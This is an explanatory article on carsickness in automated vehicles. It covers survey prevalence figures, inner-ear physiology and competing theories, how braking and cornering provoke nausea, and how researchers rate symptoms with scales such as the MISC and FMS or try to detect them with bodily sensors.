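# Motion sickness as a test criterion for self-driving vehicles: how rider discomfort is measured and why tests leave it out

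## What is carsickness, and how many riders would it affect when nobody drives?

Carsickness is the motion sickness that people get from riding in a road vehicle. Like seasickness and airsickness, it ranges from vague unease to vomiting. Most researchers attribute it to sensory conflict, a mismatch between the motion the senses detect and the motion the brain expects. Drivers suffer less than passengers because they know what the car is about to do. In a self-driving vehicle, an automated system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, and while it does, everyone aboard is a passenger. The people who program the vehicle also decide how it brakes and corners, so its software partly determines how sick riders get, and it makes sense to ask whether tests of these vehicles should measure motion sickness.

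### From unease to vomiting

*An international survey on the incidence and modulating factors of carsickness* (Schmidt, Kuiper and colleagues, 2020) reports that cold sweat, dizziness, pallor, extra saliva and apathy tend to come first. If the motion continues, nausea may follow, then retching and finally vomiting. The order and severity of symptoms vary a good deal from person to person. *A Review of Motion Sickness in Automated Vehicles* (Dam and Jeon) describes a questionnaire that sorts the symptoms into four groups: stomach, head (faintness, light-headedness), skin (sweating, feeling hot) and drowsiness. Drowsiness is easy to overlook because riders who get sleepy in a car rarely think of motion sickness. Doctors call vomiting emesis, so every symptom short of vomiting is called a pre-emesis symptom.

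Symptoms can start well within an ordinary commute. People in the survey by Schmidt and colleagues estimated that symptoms began after 14 to 19 minutes on average, and sooner when they were reading or using a device than in bends and stop-and-go traffic. In *Sick of being driven?*, Metzulat, Metz and colleagues (2025) asked sufferers how soon symptoms began when they did something else while riding, and about a third answered "immediately" or "within five minutes". The symptoms also outlast the ride. Three in ten of the same people said they needed ten to thirty minutes to recover, and 9% needed more than an hour.

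Older research counted vomiting, and the international vibration standard ISO 2631-1 still predicts the percentage of people who vomit. But a University of Michigan team told the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International that anyone who designs self-driving vehicles around a vomiting response has "really missed the mark", because what matters is whether a passenger can use a phone or get some work done. Diels, Ye and colleagues (2022) argue in *Motion sickness in automated vehicles* that mild symptoms may do more harm than obvious ones. Unlike a rider who vomits, one with a slight headache and no wish to go on reading may never connect the symptoms with the car's motion, and may come to dislike being driven by a machine.

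That last step is conjecture, and the survey evidence so far does not support it. Metzulat and colleagues found that people who often get carsick were, if anything, slightly more willing to use automated driving than people who never do (a correlation of about 0.1). They collected the answers in 2022, when hardly any respondents can have ridden in a self-driving vehicle, so the answers reflect the idea of automated driving rather than experience of it. The worry has lasted, though, and in September 2026 the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology titled an announcement *Motion Sickness May Challenge Autonomous Driving*.

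### Acceleration, frequency and jerk

A car's riders feel acceleration in three directions. Braking and speeding up cause acceleration along the length of the car (longitudinal), cornering causes it sideways (lateral), and bumps and dips cause it up and down (vertical). Acceleration is measured in metres per second squared (m/s²). A car that slows from 50 km/h to a standstill in seven seconds decelerates at about 2 m/s². In a bend, lateral acceleration is the speed squared divided by the radius of the curve, so riders in a car taking a tight 25-metre bend at 30 km/h feel about 2.8 m/s², a little under a third of gravity. Dam and Jeon cite an experiment in which a car reached 2.84 m/s² even though it was deliberately driven defensively through a town.

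Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, in m/s³. If a driver brakes at 2 m/s² and holds the pedal steady until the car stops, riders feel a lurch at the end because the deceleration drops to zero in perhaps a tenth of a second, a jerk of 20 m/s³. Easing off the pedal over the last second keeps the jerk near 2 m/s³.

For carsickness, the frequency of a motion, meaning how many times a second it repeats, in hertz (Hz), matters as much as its strength. Suppose a car's speed rises and falls in a smooth wave, with acceleration peaking at 2 m/s² each way. At 0.2 Hz, which feels like driving in traffic, each wave takes five seconds, the speed swings by about 11 km/h, and the rider drifts about 1.3 metres ahead of and then behind where they would be at a steady speed. At 5 Hz, which feels like a buzz through the seat, the same peak acceleration moves the rider only 2 millimetres. (The distance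 is the peak acceleration divided by (2πf)², where f is the frequency, so it shrinks with the square of the frequency.)

Carsickness comes from slow, low-frequency motion. In the model behind ISO 2631-1, as Diels and colleagues summarise it, sickness increases with frequency up to about 0.2 Hz and then declines, with virtually no vomiting above 1 Hz. When car engineers talk about ride comfort, they usually mean mostly vibration above about 1 Hz, which comes from the road surface and which springs, dampers and seats are designed to absorb. A limousine on fresh asphalt may therefore score very well for vibration and still make its passengers ill if the driver keeps touching the brake. A rattling van on a straight, empty road is unpleasant but unlikely to make anyone sick.

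The 0.2 Hz figure needs some care because it comes from vertical motion, as on ships, whereas carsickness comes mainly from the horizontal motion of speeding up, braking and cornering. The Dutch research organisation TNO tested horizontal motion on about 200 people. According to *Joint research on motion sickness essential for autonomous vehicle acceptance* (2024), it found that the seasickness pattern, which is worst at roughly one cycle every six seconds, carried over broadly but not exactly. City driving produces plenty of motion in this slow range. The Michigan team built a 20-minute test drive from records of real driving, averaging 25 braking events, 45 left turns and 30 right turns, or one manoeuvre every twelve seconds.

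### What riders plan to do

Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan asked more than 3,200 adults in the United States and five other countries what they would do in a self-driving vehicle. More than a third of the Americans named reading, texting, watching films or television, playing games or working, PropertyCasualty360 (2015) reported. People who get carsick blame these same activities. In the survey by Schmidt and colleagues, 67% of people who had recently been carsick said reading in a car was likely or very likely to make them sick, 62% said so of using a device and 58% of watching video. Diederichs, Herrmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Activities that Correlate with Motion Sickness in Driving Cars*, arrived at much the same list in six countries, and added turning round in the seat. In an email quoted by Sherman (2015), in *Self-driving cars can make people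 sick, study says*, Sivak said that many of the activities that make sickness worse are the ones that promoters present as a benefit of self-driving vehicles.

Looking up from the screen helps, but it doesn't prevent carsickness for everyone. In the survey by Schmidt and colleagues, 45% of recent sufferers said they got sick only when they spent a while doing something other than looking ahead. The other 55% said they could get sick even if they looked out the whole time.

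### From two ninths to two thirds

Diels and colleagues support their concern with a simple calculation. Passengers make up about a third of car occupants, and about two thirds of passengers suffer from carsickness, so about 22% (2/9) of all occupants suffer today. If every occupant becomes a passenger, that share triples to about two thirds.

Drivers also get carsick, although the sum treats them as immune. According to TNO, 62% of passengers and 24% of drivers are prone to motion sickness. With one passenger to every two drivers, 37% of occupants are prone today and 62% would be once nobody drives, an increase by a factor of 1.7 instead of 3. Schmidt and colleagues found that 46% of passengers and 17% of drivers had been carsick in the past five years. The same calculation with their figures gives an increase from 27% to 46%, also a factor of 1.7.

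There may be a hidden effect in the other direction. More than half of the sufferers in the survey by Metzulat and colleagues said that taking over the driving had cured or eased their sickness. Some of today's drivers presumably drive for that reason, and they could not do so in a self-driving vehicle.

The word "suffer" is a larger problem. In 1975, the psychologists Reason and Brand asked students whether they had *ever* been carsick, and two thirds said yes. That includes anyone who was ill once as a child. The figure describes how many people are liable to carsickness and doesn't show how many would feel ill on a given ride to work.

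Sivak and Schoettle (2015), in *Motion Sickness in Self-Driving Vehicles*, addressed that question more directly and got a far smaller estimate. They calculated how often and how severely people would get sick based on the activities those people expected to do while riding, but didn't test anyone in a vehicle. Their estimate has one range for frequency and another for severity, which the table lists separately.

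| Source | Who | What counts as sick | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diels and colleagues | All occupants, if nobody drives | Suffers from carsickness | 67% |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Regular car users in Brazil, China, Germany, the UK and the US | Any symptoms as a passenger, past five years | 46% |
| Schmidt and colleagues | The same | Any symptoms in a car, whole life | 59% |
| Metzulat and colleagues | Adults in Germany, Poland, Spain and Sweden | Ever carsick as an adult passenger | 30% |
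| Sivak and Schoettle | American adults in self-driving vehicles | Some level of sickness, "often, usually, or always" | 6–10% |
| Sivak and Schoettle | The same | Moderate or severe sickness at some time | 6–12% |

### Why the figures disagree

Most of the gap between 67% and 6% comes from differences in what was asked. In the survey by Metzulat and colleagues, three quarters of the people who had been carsick as adults said they were rarely or sometimes carsick in the front passenger seat. Only 2.5% said always, which is less than 1% of everyone asked. So 30% or even 60% of a population can have been carsick while fewer than 10% are carsick often. This could easily be the case, and the Michigan estimate does not contradict the surveys.

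The two large surveys are harder to reconcile. Metzulat and colleagues' figure for an adult lifetime is 30%, while Schmidt and colleagues' figure for just five years is 46%, although the longer period should give the higher figure. The choice of countries explains part of this, since China, at 62%, raises Schmidt and colleagues' average. But in Germany, which both surveys covered, the five-year figure is still higher, at 34% against 23%. Schmidt and colleagues surveyed only people who travelled regularly, and half of their sample relied mainly on public transport. Metzulat and colleagues took a broader sample, and found that people who ride in the front passenger seat once or twice a week report more carsickness than people who never do. They suspect that this accounts for much of the difference between the surveys. The wording may matter too, because somebody who once felt a bit dizzy might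 report "any symptoms of motion sickness" but not call that being carsick.

Carsickness rates vary widely between groups of riders. Schmidt and colleagues found that 82% of Chinese women under 30 reported carsickness, compared with fewer than 12% of Brazilian men aged 50 and over. Both surveys found more sickness in women than in men and more in younger adults than in older ones. Differences between countries could reflect roads, driving styles, phone habits, ancestry or willingness to report symptoms, and neither survey can separate these causes. A company that runs self-driving taxis for young city dwellers should not expect the same rates as one that mainly carries pensioners.

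All of these numbers rest on memory or calculation, but a few recent studies have observed people as they ride. In *Observing passenger behaviour and motion sickness development in autonomous vehicles* (2025), 44 people travelled in highly automated vehicles on public roads in Wolfsburg, Germany, and did whatever they liked. They used a phone or tablet on 89% of the trips and read a book on 41%. About 22% of the trips ended early because the rider had reached 6 on the Motion Illness Symptoms Classification (MISC), a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (vomiting) on which 6 marks the beginning of nausea. Although the 22% amounts to only ten trips, it is much higher than the Michigan calculation suggests, since that calculation's 6 to 12% covers moderate or severe sickness at any time, not just on one ride.

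People prone to carsickness can feel sick on most of their rides. *Carsickness occurrence and influencing factors in a naturalistic environment* (2025) followed 25 susceptible passengers on their normal travel around Stuttgart for four weeks, during which they logged their symptoms in an app. They felt sick on 210 of 277 recorded rides, after about nine minutes on average, although their most common activities were talking, looking out of the window and listening to music. This rate can't be generalized to the public, but the results suggest that avoiding laptops would not be enough to protect the susceptible minority.

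Counts of sick riders can also miss people who avoid sickness by changing what they do in the car. In a survey of 611 people that accompanied the Wolfsburg rides, 52% said they avoid reading, screens and similar activities so as not to get sick. Metzulat and colleagues asked sufferers which remedies had helped them, and stopping such an activity was the most common answer, at 72%. Riders who give up these activities may stay well, but they lose the free time that the vehicle was meant to provide.

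## How do braking, accelerating and cornering make a passenger sick?

Carsickness depends more on the inner ear than on the eyes. According to Lackner's *Motion sickness* (2014), only people without working balance organs are fully immune to motion sickness. Blind people do get it, as Bos, Diels and Souman note in *Beyond Seasickness* (2022). What a rider looks at can still make the sickness much better or worse.

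### What the inner ear senses

Each inner ear has five balance organs (described in detail in Reuten, *Sickness in Motion*, 2024). Three are the semicircular canals, fluid-filled loops that respond to rotation. When the head starts to turn, the fluid lags behind and bends tiny hair cells. The other two are the otolith organs, where a layer of jelly carrying small crystals lies over the hair cells. The crystals are heavier than the tissue around them, so they shift when the head tilts or when the whole head speeds up or slows down.

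The inner ear's balance organs sense braking, accelerating and cornering, but not steady speed. An airline passenger with the blind down doesn't feel the plane moving at 900 km/h, and a car travelling at a constant 120 km/h on a straight road stimulates these organs very little.

The otoliths also cannot distinguish tilt from acceleration, because they register only the sum of gravity and acceleration. Suppose a car brakes at 2 m/s². Gravity pulls the crystals down at 9.81 m/s², and braking makes them press forward as if they were also pulled ahead at 2 m/s². The combined pull points about 11.5 degrees forward of vertical (arctan(2/9.81)), so the crystals shift almost exactly as they would if the car were parked nose-down on a 20% slope. But the cabin looks level, because the seat, the dashboard and the phone in the rider's hand have all slowed down together.

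The brain can use the canals to tell braking from a forward tilt. If the head had pitched forward by 11.5 degrees, the canals would have signalled the rotation. If they signal nothing, the car is probably braking. This works well for sudden changes but badly for slow ones, because a slow tilt involves so little angular acceleration that the canals hardly respond. This may partly explain why slow motion, around 0.2 Hz, makes people sick and rapid vibration does not.

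Braking and cornering change the direction of the force a passenger feels as gravity, while a bump in the road mostly changes its strength. In laboratory experiments that Diels and colleagues describe, moving people forwards and backwards caused more sickness than moving them up and down at the same frequencies and peak acceleration.

### How a wrong prediction becomes nausea

Signals from the senses are noisy and delayed. Reuten notes that people take about 110 milliseconds to respond when they see a target move. Most theorists therefore assume that the brain predicts the body's motion instead of waiting for these signals.

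When someone walks, the brain sends commands to the muscles and keeps a copy. It uses that copy and past experience to estimate how the body will move and which signals should come back from the eyes, inner ear and muscles. It then compares the estimate with the actual signals and uses any difference to correct itself. Walking produces small differences and makes nobody sick. When a car brakes, the passenger's brain has sent no command, so it has no copy to work from and the difference is larger. In this account, the difference itself causes sickness, and a larger difference causes more.

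Motion sickness builds up over minutes as the mismatches repeat, so a single touch of the brakes makes hardly anyone ill. It is much less clear why a mismatch should upset the stomach. One evolutionary explanation is that the brain mistakes the mismatch for the effects of a swallowed poison. Lackner describes the limitations of that idea and concludes that no fully adequate theory of motion sickness exists.

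### Three theories and what separates them

In 1975, Reason and Brand proposed the modern form of sensory conflict theory, which attributes motion sickness to a conflict between signals from the senses and the signals the brain expects, based on a "neural store" of earlier motion. Earlier writers had blamed conflicts between one sense and another, but Reason and Brand noted that these conflicts continue even after people get used to a sickening motion. Their theory predicts that sickness should fade as the brain's expectations adjust, and people do get less sick after long or repeated exposure.

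Bles, Bos and colleagues narrowed the theory to a single mismatch, between the vertical a person senses and the vertical the brain expects. In the braking example, that mismatch is the 11.5 degrees. Motion that doesn't change the sensed vertical should therefore not cause sickness, even if it makes the senses disagree in other ways.

Some evidence fits this. Diels and colleagues cite experiments in which turning people about an axis through the head, which produces very little linear acceleration, did not make them sick. Rolling people from side to side by 8 degrees caused only mild symptoms, and rolling combined with sideways motion was clearly worse than either alone. These results don't rule out the broader theory, which can include the same mismatches. Ordinary driving can't easily settle the question, because a car that turns also accelerates sideways, which makes the effects of the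 two motions hard to separate.

Riccio and Stoffregen's postural instability theory holds that people get sick when motion makes their posture unstable, so instability should precede sickness and predict who gets it. *Moving in a Moving World*, a review of the field, cites several studies in which unsteadiness and sickness went together. It also identifies the theory's main difficulty, which is that people get motion sick while sitting or lying down, when they have little balancing to do. A defender could reply that a seated passenger still has to steady the head. It is harder to explain why people without balance organs are immune, since they are hardly steadier than everyone else.

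Balance tests have given mixed results. *Postural stability in individuals with and without motion sickness* (Cruz, de Freitas and colleagues, 2026) found that people with motion sickness performed normally. *Motion sickness susceptibility modulates the impact of electrical vestibular stimulation* also reports normal standing balance in highly susceptible people, but when an electric current disturbed their balance signals, they swayed more than others if they had no visual cues. Neither result refutes Riccio and Stoffregen's theory, which concerns instability during the sickening motion. But the normal scores count against the simpler idea that people who get carsick just have poor balance.

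Researchers disagree about how much the theories conflict. *Idiosyncratic multisensory reweighting as the common cause for motion sickness susceptibility* calls them "diametrically opposed", because instability causes sickness in one and results from it in the other. Bos and colleagues consider them largely compatible, except for the claim that instability is both necessary and sufficient for sickness.

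### Why drivers suffer less

Drivers know when the car is about to brake because they operate the brakes. Reuten describes a 1991 experiment in which Rolnick and Lubow put two people in a rotating device and gave one of them the controls. Both went through the same motion, but the person in control got less sick.

People get less sick when they can predict a movement, even if they cannot control it. In *Knowing What's Coming* (2019), Kuiper, Bos and colleagues moved people back and forth along a straight line with pauses in between. Sickness ratings were 52% higher when the timing or direction of the next movement was unpredictable than when the pattern was regular. In a second paper, also titled *Knowing what's coming*, they tested a warning. Twenty people sat on a sled that made repeated 9-metre runs for 15 minutes, in a direction they could not guess. A recorded voice said "forward" or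 "backward". Ratings were 17% lower when the voice spoke one second before the movement than when it spoke during the movement.

These results are a problem for any measure based only on the vehicle's motion, because the sled moved the same way with and without a useful warning. They do not settle the argument between the theories, since someone who knows what is coming can also brace for it.

Warnings seem to reduce sickness modestly. In Reuten's first sled experiment, vibration cues made no significant improvement. In a second, both sounds and vibrations lowered the sickness ratings, but again not significantly. Reuten did not conclude that warnings work in general until after pooling these results with Kuiper's. In a later test with a real car on a track, vibrations did reduce sickness.

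Drivers also tilt their heads into a bend, while passengers let theirs swing outwards. In *Can Passenger's Active Head Tilt Decrease The Severity of Carsickness?* (2015), front-seat passengers rode through a slalom of cones for up to 20 laps. They reported less sickness when they copied the driver's head movement than when they sat naturally. Copying the driver also reduced sickness when passengers closed their eyes, though keeping them open helped further (*Effect of passengers' active head tilt and opening/closure of eyes*, 2017).

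This fits the felt-vertical theory, because leaning into the bend brings the head closer to the direction that now feels like "down". But Diels and colleagues cite work comparing active and passive head tilt, which suggested that making the movement oneself can matter more than the tilt.

### Reading, screens and the view ahead

A passenger who reads loses sight of the road and so gets no warning of the next bend. The page also stays still in front of the eyes while the inner ear registers motion. In an early experiment by Probst and colleagues, which Diels and colleagues summarise, rear-seat passengers were sickest when they read a map, less sick with their eyes closed, and least sick when they looked in the direction of travel. Closing the eyes removes both the view of the road and the still page. Passengers were less sick this way than when reading but sicker than when looking ahead, so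 both effects probably contribute.

The position of a screen also affects how sick passengers get. Diels and colleagues report two studies in which passengers got less sick with a head-up display than with one they had to look down at, presumably because they could still see the road at the edge of their vision. A survey of public transport passengers found the most sickness towards the back of the vehicle, where people could see least of the road ahead.

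Backward-facing seats probably add to the problem, because the rider sees only road that the car has already covered. Reuten lists these seats, along with large screens and small windows, as features of proposed self-driving interiors that restrict the outside view and make the motion harder to anticipate.

Surveys can be misleading here. In *Do Electric Vehicles Induce More Motion Sickness Than Fuel Vehicles?*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 639 people in China about their latest episode of carsickness. Those who had been watching a screen built into the car reported milder symptoms than those who had not, probably because people who get badly carsick have learned not to watch.

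### What everyday manoeuvres do to the rider

The braking calculation also works for other manoeuvres. The values below are illustrative and don't include how the car leans on its springs.

| Manoeuvre | Peak acceleration | Tilt of the felt "down" |
|---|---|---|
| Braking at a steady 2 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 11.5° forward |
| 25-metre bend at 30 km/h | 2.8 m/s² | 16° outward |
| Lane change of 3.5 m, taking 5 seconds | 0.9 m/s² | 5° to one side, then the other |
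| The same lane change in 3 seconds | 2.4 m/s² | 14° to one side, then the other |
| Roundabout at 20 km/h, 15-metre radius | 2.1 m/s² | 12°, changing sides twice |

At a roundabout, the car brakes, steers towards the kerb, goes round the island, steers towards the kerb again to leave, and speeds up, all within a few seconds. A lane change can be almost imperceptible or quite unpleasant depending on how long it takes, as the two rows in the table show.

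Stop-and-go traffic does the same thing along the length of the car. In *Assessment of vestibulo-ocular reflex and its adaptation during stop-and-go car rides*, test drivers followed a lead car for about 11 minutes at an average of 12 km/h. Acceleration peaked at 2.2 m/s² and braking at 2.3 m/s², so the felt vertical swung by up to 13 degrees each way. The strongest part of the motion repeated about once every 14 seconds.

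Tang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of different road scenarios*, drove ten people prone to motion sickness through six kinds of road and asked them to rank the roads by how sickening they were. On a scale from 0 to 10, an uphill S-curve scored 8.4 and a downhill one 7.7. Sudden stopping and starting scored 6.3, gentler speeding up and slowing down 4.4, and single turns 2.0 or less. The order makes sense, because an S-curve reverses the sideways acceleration, unlike a single turn. But the group was very small, and because the scores come from rankings, they show which roads were worse, not how ill anyone felt.

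### Do electric cars make people sicker?

Many passengers are sure that braking, accelerating and cornering make them sick. Tsui (2026), in *Why Do Some People Get Carsick In Teslas*, writes that getting sick in electric cars but not in petrol ones is "very much a thing", and lists quick acceleration, no engine noise and strong regenerative braking as the usual reasons. In regenerative braking, the motor works as a generator, which slows the car and recharges the battery. In many electric cars it starts as soon as the driver lifts a foot from the accelerator, so the car may slow sharply before the driver touches the brake pedal.

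Each reason is plausible, but press reports often overstate the evidence. The summary of NPO Radio 1's *Dit is waarom je sneller misselijk wordt in een elektrische auto* credits TNO with finding that about 60% of people get carsick in an electric car, but the article itself gives that figure for passengers in general, as TNO does. TechSpot refers to research from 2020 that singled out missing engine noise. This may be Kuiper's experiment with the recorded voice, which involved neither an engine nor a car.

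In the survey by Xie and colleagues, which compared electric and combustion cars directly, about 18% of respondents said they were frequently or always sick as passengers in electric cars, against 33% in combustion cars. After adjusting for susceptibility and other differences, the researchers concluded that sickness was less frequent in electric cars but more severe. The finding on severity depends heavily on the statistical model. In the unadjusted answers, among people who had been sick, 27% described their latest episode in an electric car as "quite ill" or "absolutely dreadful", compared with 34% for combustion cars. Respondents also came from car forums and social media, where people with a complaint may have been more likely to take part.

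In *Exploring the Effects of Regenerative Braking and the Auditory Cues*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested regenerative braking in a controlled experiment. Sixteen young people susceptible to motion sickness rode in an electric car on a closed road while watching documentaries on a tablet. The car's speed rose and fell between 30 and 40 km/h nearly fifty times in 20 minutes. It slowed at up to 0.5 m/s² on some rides, which tilts the direction that feels vertical by about 3 degrees, and at up to 1.5 m/s² on others, which tilts it by about 9 degrees.

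Stronger braking made people sicker. On rides without sound cues, the share of riders at 6 or above on the MISC, where nausea begins, was on average 25 percentage points higher with strong braking than with weak. Across all the rides, the share at 4 or above grew by 3.3 percentage points a minute with strong braking and by 1.8 with weak. The analysis treats each minute as a separate observation although they all came from the same 16 people, so its very small p-values make the results look more certain than they are. Eight of the 64 rides stopped early because of sickness, and seven of those had strong braking.

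The experiment also suggests that engine noise may affect sickness. On half the rides, loudspeakers played a sound that grew louder as the car accelerated or slowed more sharply. With strong braking, the sound cut the share of riders at 6 or above by 12 percentage points. With weak braking, it raised the share at 4 or above by 7.5 percentage points, possibly because it drew attention to motion that riders would otherwise have ignored. A quiet cabin could therefore reduce or worsen sickness, depending on how the car is driven.

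The experiment compared strong and weak deceleration in one electric car, but a petrol car can slow down just as hard if its driver brakes hard. To show that electric cars inherently cause more sickness, researchers would have to drive the same riders in the same way in both kinds of car, which neither the survey nor the braking experiment did. The distinction matters for self-driving vehicles because software sets the deceleration, rather than a driver lifting a foot off a pedal, and it can make an electric motor slow the car at 0.5 m/s² as easily as at 1.5 m/s².

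## How is sickness measured in riders?

Researchers almost always measure how sick riders feel by asking them. During the ride, passengers call out a number every minute or two to rate how sick they feel. They also fill in longer questionnaires before and after the ride. Sensors for heart rate or sweat might one day replace the questions, but so far they work poorly on people whose reactions the researchers haven't already recorded.

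### The MISC, level by level

Many recent studies use the MISC, the 0-to-10 scale from the Wolfsburg rides. Its inventors called it the "misery scale" and first used it on ships. Jelte Bos and two co-authors published the present version in 2005 after trying it in a ship-motion simulator. The table lists its levels and rates how unpleasant each one is, from 0 (least) to 1 (most). The ratings come from *How feelings of unpleasantness develop during the progression of motion sickness symptoms* (Reuten, Nooij and colleagues, 2021).

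| MISC | What the rider feels | Unpleasantness (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No problems | not rated |
| 1 | Some discomfort, no specific symptoms | 0.02 |
| 2 | Vague dizziness, warmth, headache, tiredness, sweating or similar, but no nausea | 0.11 |
| 3 | A little of the same | 0.19 |
| 4 | Rather a lot of the same | 0.39 |
| 5 | Severe symptoms of the same kind | 0.58 |
| 6 | A little nausea | 0.31 |
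| 7 | Rather strong nausea | 0.60 |
| 8 | Severe nausea | 0.76 |
| 9 | Retching | 0.77 |
| 10 | Vomiting | 0.94 |

On this scale, any nausea scores higher than every other symptom. A rider with a severe headache but no nausea scores 5, while one with slight nausea and no other symptoms scores 6. The ranking follows the usual course of motion sickness, so an experimenter can tell from the score roughly how close a rider is to vomiting. Riders who know the scale can answer in a second, even with their eyes closed, and then return to what they were doing.

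The order of symptoms holds up fairly well. Reuten and colleagues examined 528 sessions in which people gave repeated MISC ratings, and the score fell from one rating to the next in only 4% of cases. Sweating may be in the wrong place, though. The scale lists it among the earlier symptoms, but De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2022) point out in *Relating individual motion sickness levels to subjective discomfort ratings* that the 24 people in the 2005 simulator test consistently ranked it as starting after nausea.

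### Does a higher score feel worse?

The unpleasantness ratings rise steadily up to level 5, then drop by almost half at level 6. Reuten and colleagues collected these ratings from 109 people, who either drew lines to show how unpleasant each description was or picked the worse of two descriptions. Both methods produced the drop. They suggest this is probably because a little nausea interferes less with daily life than a severe headache or severe dizziness. When people rated a session they had just been through, the drop was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

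Scales that measure only how bad someone feels can show improvement even as vomiting gets closer. The best known is the Fast Motion Sickness scale (FMS), on which people rate their sickness from 0 (none) to 20 ("frank sickness"), with no symptoms attached to the numbers in between. In the FMS sessions that Reuten and colleagues analysed, the score fell from one rating to the next in 8% of cases overall and in 24% around the middle of the scale. They see a practical danger if a self-driving vehicle drives more gently whenever its passenger reports feeling worse. When nausea replaces a headache, the passenger may report feeling better, and the vehicle may speed up just as vomiting becomes more likely.

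De Winkel and colleagues think the drop comes from the method. The FMS ratings came from people watching a rotating scene and the MISC ratings from people in physical motion, so the two sets are hard to compare. People who compare written descriptions at a desk are also judging words rather than discomfort they feel. When de Winkel and colleagues gave 15 people that desk task, they found the same drop. They then moved 17 people back and forth in a dark simulator at 0.3 Hz, with peak accelerations of 1 to 2.5 m/s², and afterwards asked them to rate the discomfort they had felt at each MISC level, with level 4 fixed at 100. These ratings showed no drop and followed the curve 18.9 × MISC^1.206, which gives about 71 at level 3 and 164 at level 6. Most participants equated a 6 with feeling "terrible".

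The simulator experiment is the better guide to real rides, because its participants rated discomfort they had just felt. However, the answer sheet listed the levels in numbered order, which encourages people to write rising numbers. Participants also placed words such as "bad" and "so-so", presented in random order, on the same discomfort scale, and those answers fitted the rising curve. The sessions ended at level 6, so the experiment provides no data on higher levels.

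Neither paper supports treating the levels as equal steps. Researchers routinely average MISC scores anyway, which can hide differences between riders. A mean of 3 could describe ten riders who are all slightly dizzy, or five who feel fine and five who feel sick.

### Longer questionnaires

Researchers use checklists such as the Simulator Sickness Questionnaire and the Motion Sickness Assessment Questionnaire (MSAQ) to record which symptoms a rider has, which a single number doesn't show. The MSAQ has 16 items, each rated from 1 to 9, in the four groups described earlier: stomach, head, skin and drowsiness. It works for comparing symptoms before and after a ride but takes too long to repeat every minute. Diels and colleagues add that research teams use such checklists differently. Some ask about symptoms at the end of the drive, others ask about the worst moment, and some subtract the pre-drive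 score.

The Motion Sickness Susceptibility Questionnaire (MSSQ) measures how easily a person gets sick in general, so researchers use it to choose participants. *Vestibular time constant and individual susceptibility to motion sickness in real-world driving* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the long version. People report how often they felt sick in cars, buses, trains, aircraft and boats and on swings and fairground rides, first as children under 12 and then over the past ten years. The scoring allows for kinds of transport they have never used, but the answers still depend on memory and on how much someone has travelled. A person who always drives may have had few chances to get carsick in the past ten years and could become quite ill as a passenger.

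### Why the scores don't convert

If unpleasantness does drop at the onset of nausea, halving an FMS score won't reliably give the equivalent MISC score. An FMS score of 12, or 0.6 of the scale, could then come from a rider at MISC 5 with severe dizziness or from one at MISC 7 with definite nausea. Reuten and colleagues conclude that researchers can predict unpleasantness from symptoms but can't infer symptoms from unpleasantness.

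De Winkel and colleagues are less concerned about this because they suspect that riders without training ignore the symptom labels and use the MISC as a general rating from "fine" to "vomiting". The choice of scale would then hardly matter. They may be right, but the MISC would lose its main advantage. Neither team had the same riders rate the same ride on both scales, which would be the obvious way to settle the question.

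Scales with the same range can also define their scores differently. *Measuring motion sickness in driverless cars* (Casal Moore and Gonzalez, 2019) describes a University of Michigan team's own scale from 0 to 10, on which 10 means "Need to stop the vehicle". A rider who feels rather nauseous and wants to get out would score 10 on that scale and 7 on the MISC. Scores from two versions of the same questionnaire aren't always directly comparable either. A score of 50 on the long MSSQ and 13 on the short one both mean slightly above-average susceptibility.

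### Can a sensor replace the question?

Sensors could measure sickness without interrupting riders or relying on their reports, which can be exaggerated. Researchers have tried heart rate, skin conductance (which rises with sweating) and the electrical activity of the stomach. Diels and colleagues call the results relatively unsuccessful because bodily reactions vary so much between people and even within one person. They also complain that researchers have checked only whether a signal detects sick riders, not whether it gives false alarms for healthy ones. A sweat sensor could detect every sick passenger and still be useless if it also flagged healthy passengers on hot days.

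*Motion sickness detection and mitigation in a stop-and-go passenger ride scenario* (Emond, Sauerbier and colleagues, January 2026) reported more encouraging results. Thirty people rode for 18 minutes in the front passenger seat of an electric saloon. They played a demanding game on a tablet for the first three laps and looked out of the window for the last three. In one condition, they were also given visual motion cues, a reclined seat, relaxing music, fragrance and puffs of oxygen-enriched air during the last three laps to relieve their symptoms. Symptoms were 35% lower than when passengers only looked out. Heart rate and blood oxygen were both significantly related to the sickness ratings.

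That relationship is weak support for a sickness sensor. Putting down a demanding game or listening to relaxing music can slow the heart whether or not the rider feels sick, and oxygen-enriched air can raise blood oxygen directly. To show that the signals track sickness itself, researchers would have to find the same pattern on rides where nothing else changes.

*Quantifying the Relative Contributions of Exposure Time, ECG, GSR, and Vibration-Derived Features* (Alabi, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) tested how well exposure time, heart signals, skin conductance and head vibration predict sickness ratings. The data came from 39 people who read an e-book in a simulator that reproduced four road surfaces, for 20 minutes each, and gave a MISC rating every two minutes. Computer models trained to tell ratings below 4 from ratings of 4 or more were right in 65–66% of cases when they used only the time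 since the start. Models that used heart signals, skin conductance and head vibration but not time were right in 67–70% of cases, and combining everything raised this to 76–77%.

The models were less accurate when they classified people whose data was not used in training, as a sensor in a taxi would have to do. Without time as an input, accuracy was only 57–61%. Always predicting "below 4" would have been nearly as accurate, since 57% of all the ratings were below 4. With time included, accuracy was 66–73%, and the heart and skin signals contributed almost nothing.

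Elapsed time predicted sickness unusually well in this experiment because the shaking stayed the same throughout each session. In real traffic, where smooth and rough stretches may alternate, time would be a poorer predictor and bodily signals might add more. The simulator also imitated bumpy roads rather than braking and cornering. Still, the result suggests that these signals mostly reflect how a particular person's body reacts, so a sensor might need to be calibrated to each passenger first. That calibration would depend on the passenger's own ratings, and any errors in them would carry over.

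### The Michigan test drive

*Development of a Vehicle-Based Experimental Platform for Quantifying Passenger Motion Sickness* (Jones, Sienko and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the first repeatable carsickness tests in a real car. The team ran it at Mcity, the University of Michigan's closed test site, using the 20-minute script of about 100 braking events and turns described earlier. Passengers go through the script at two speeds, 10–15 mph (16–24 km/h) and 20–25 mph (32–40 km/h). At each speed they ride once with nothing to do and once while using a small tablet to answer questions about restaurant reviews, news articles and maps. The questions make them read, search, type and spot patterns, much as they might on a commute.

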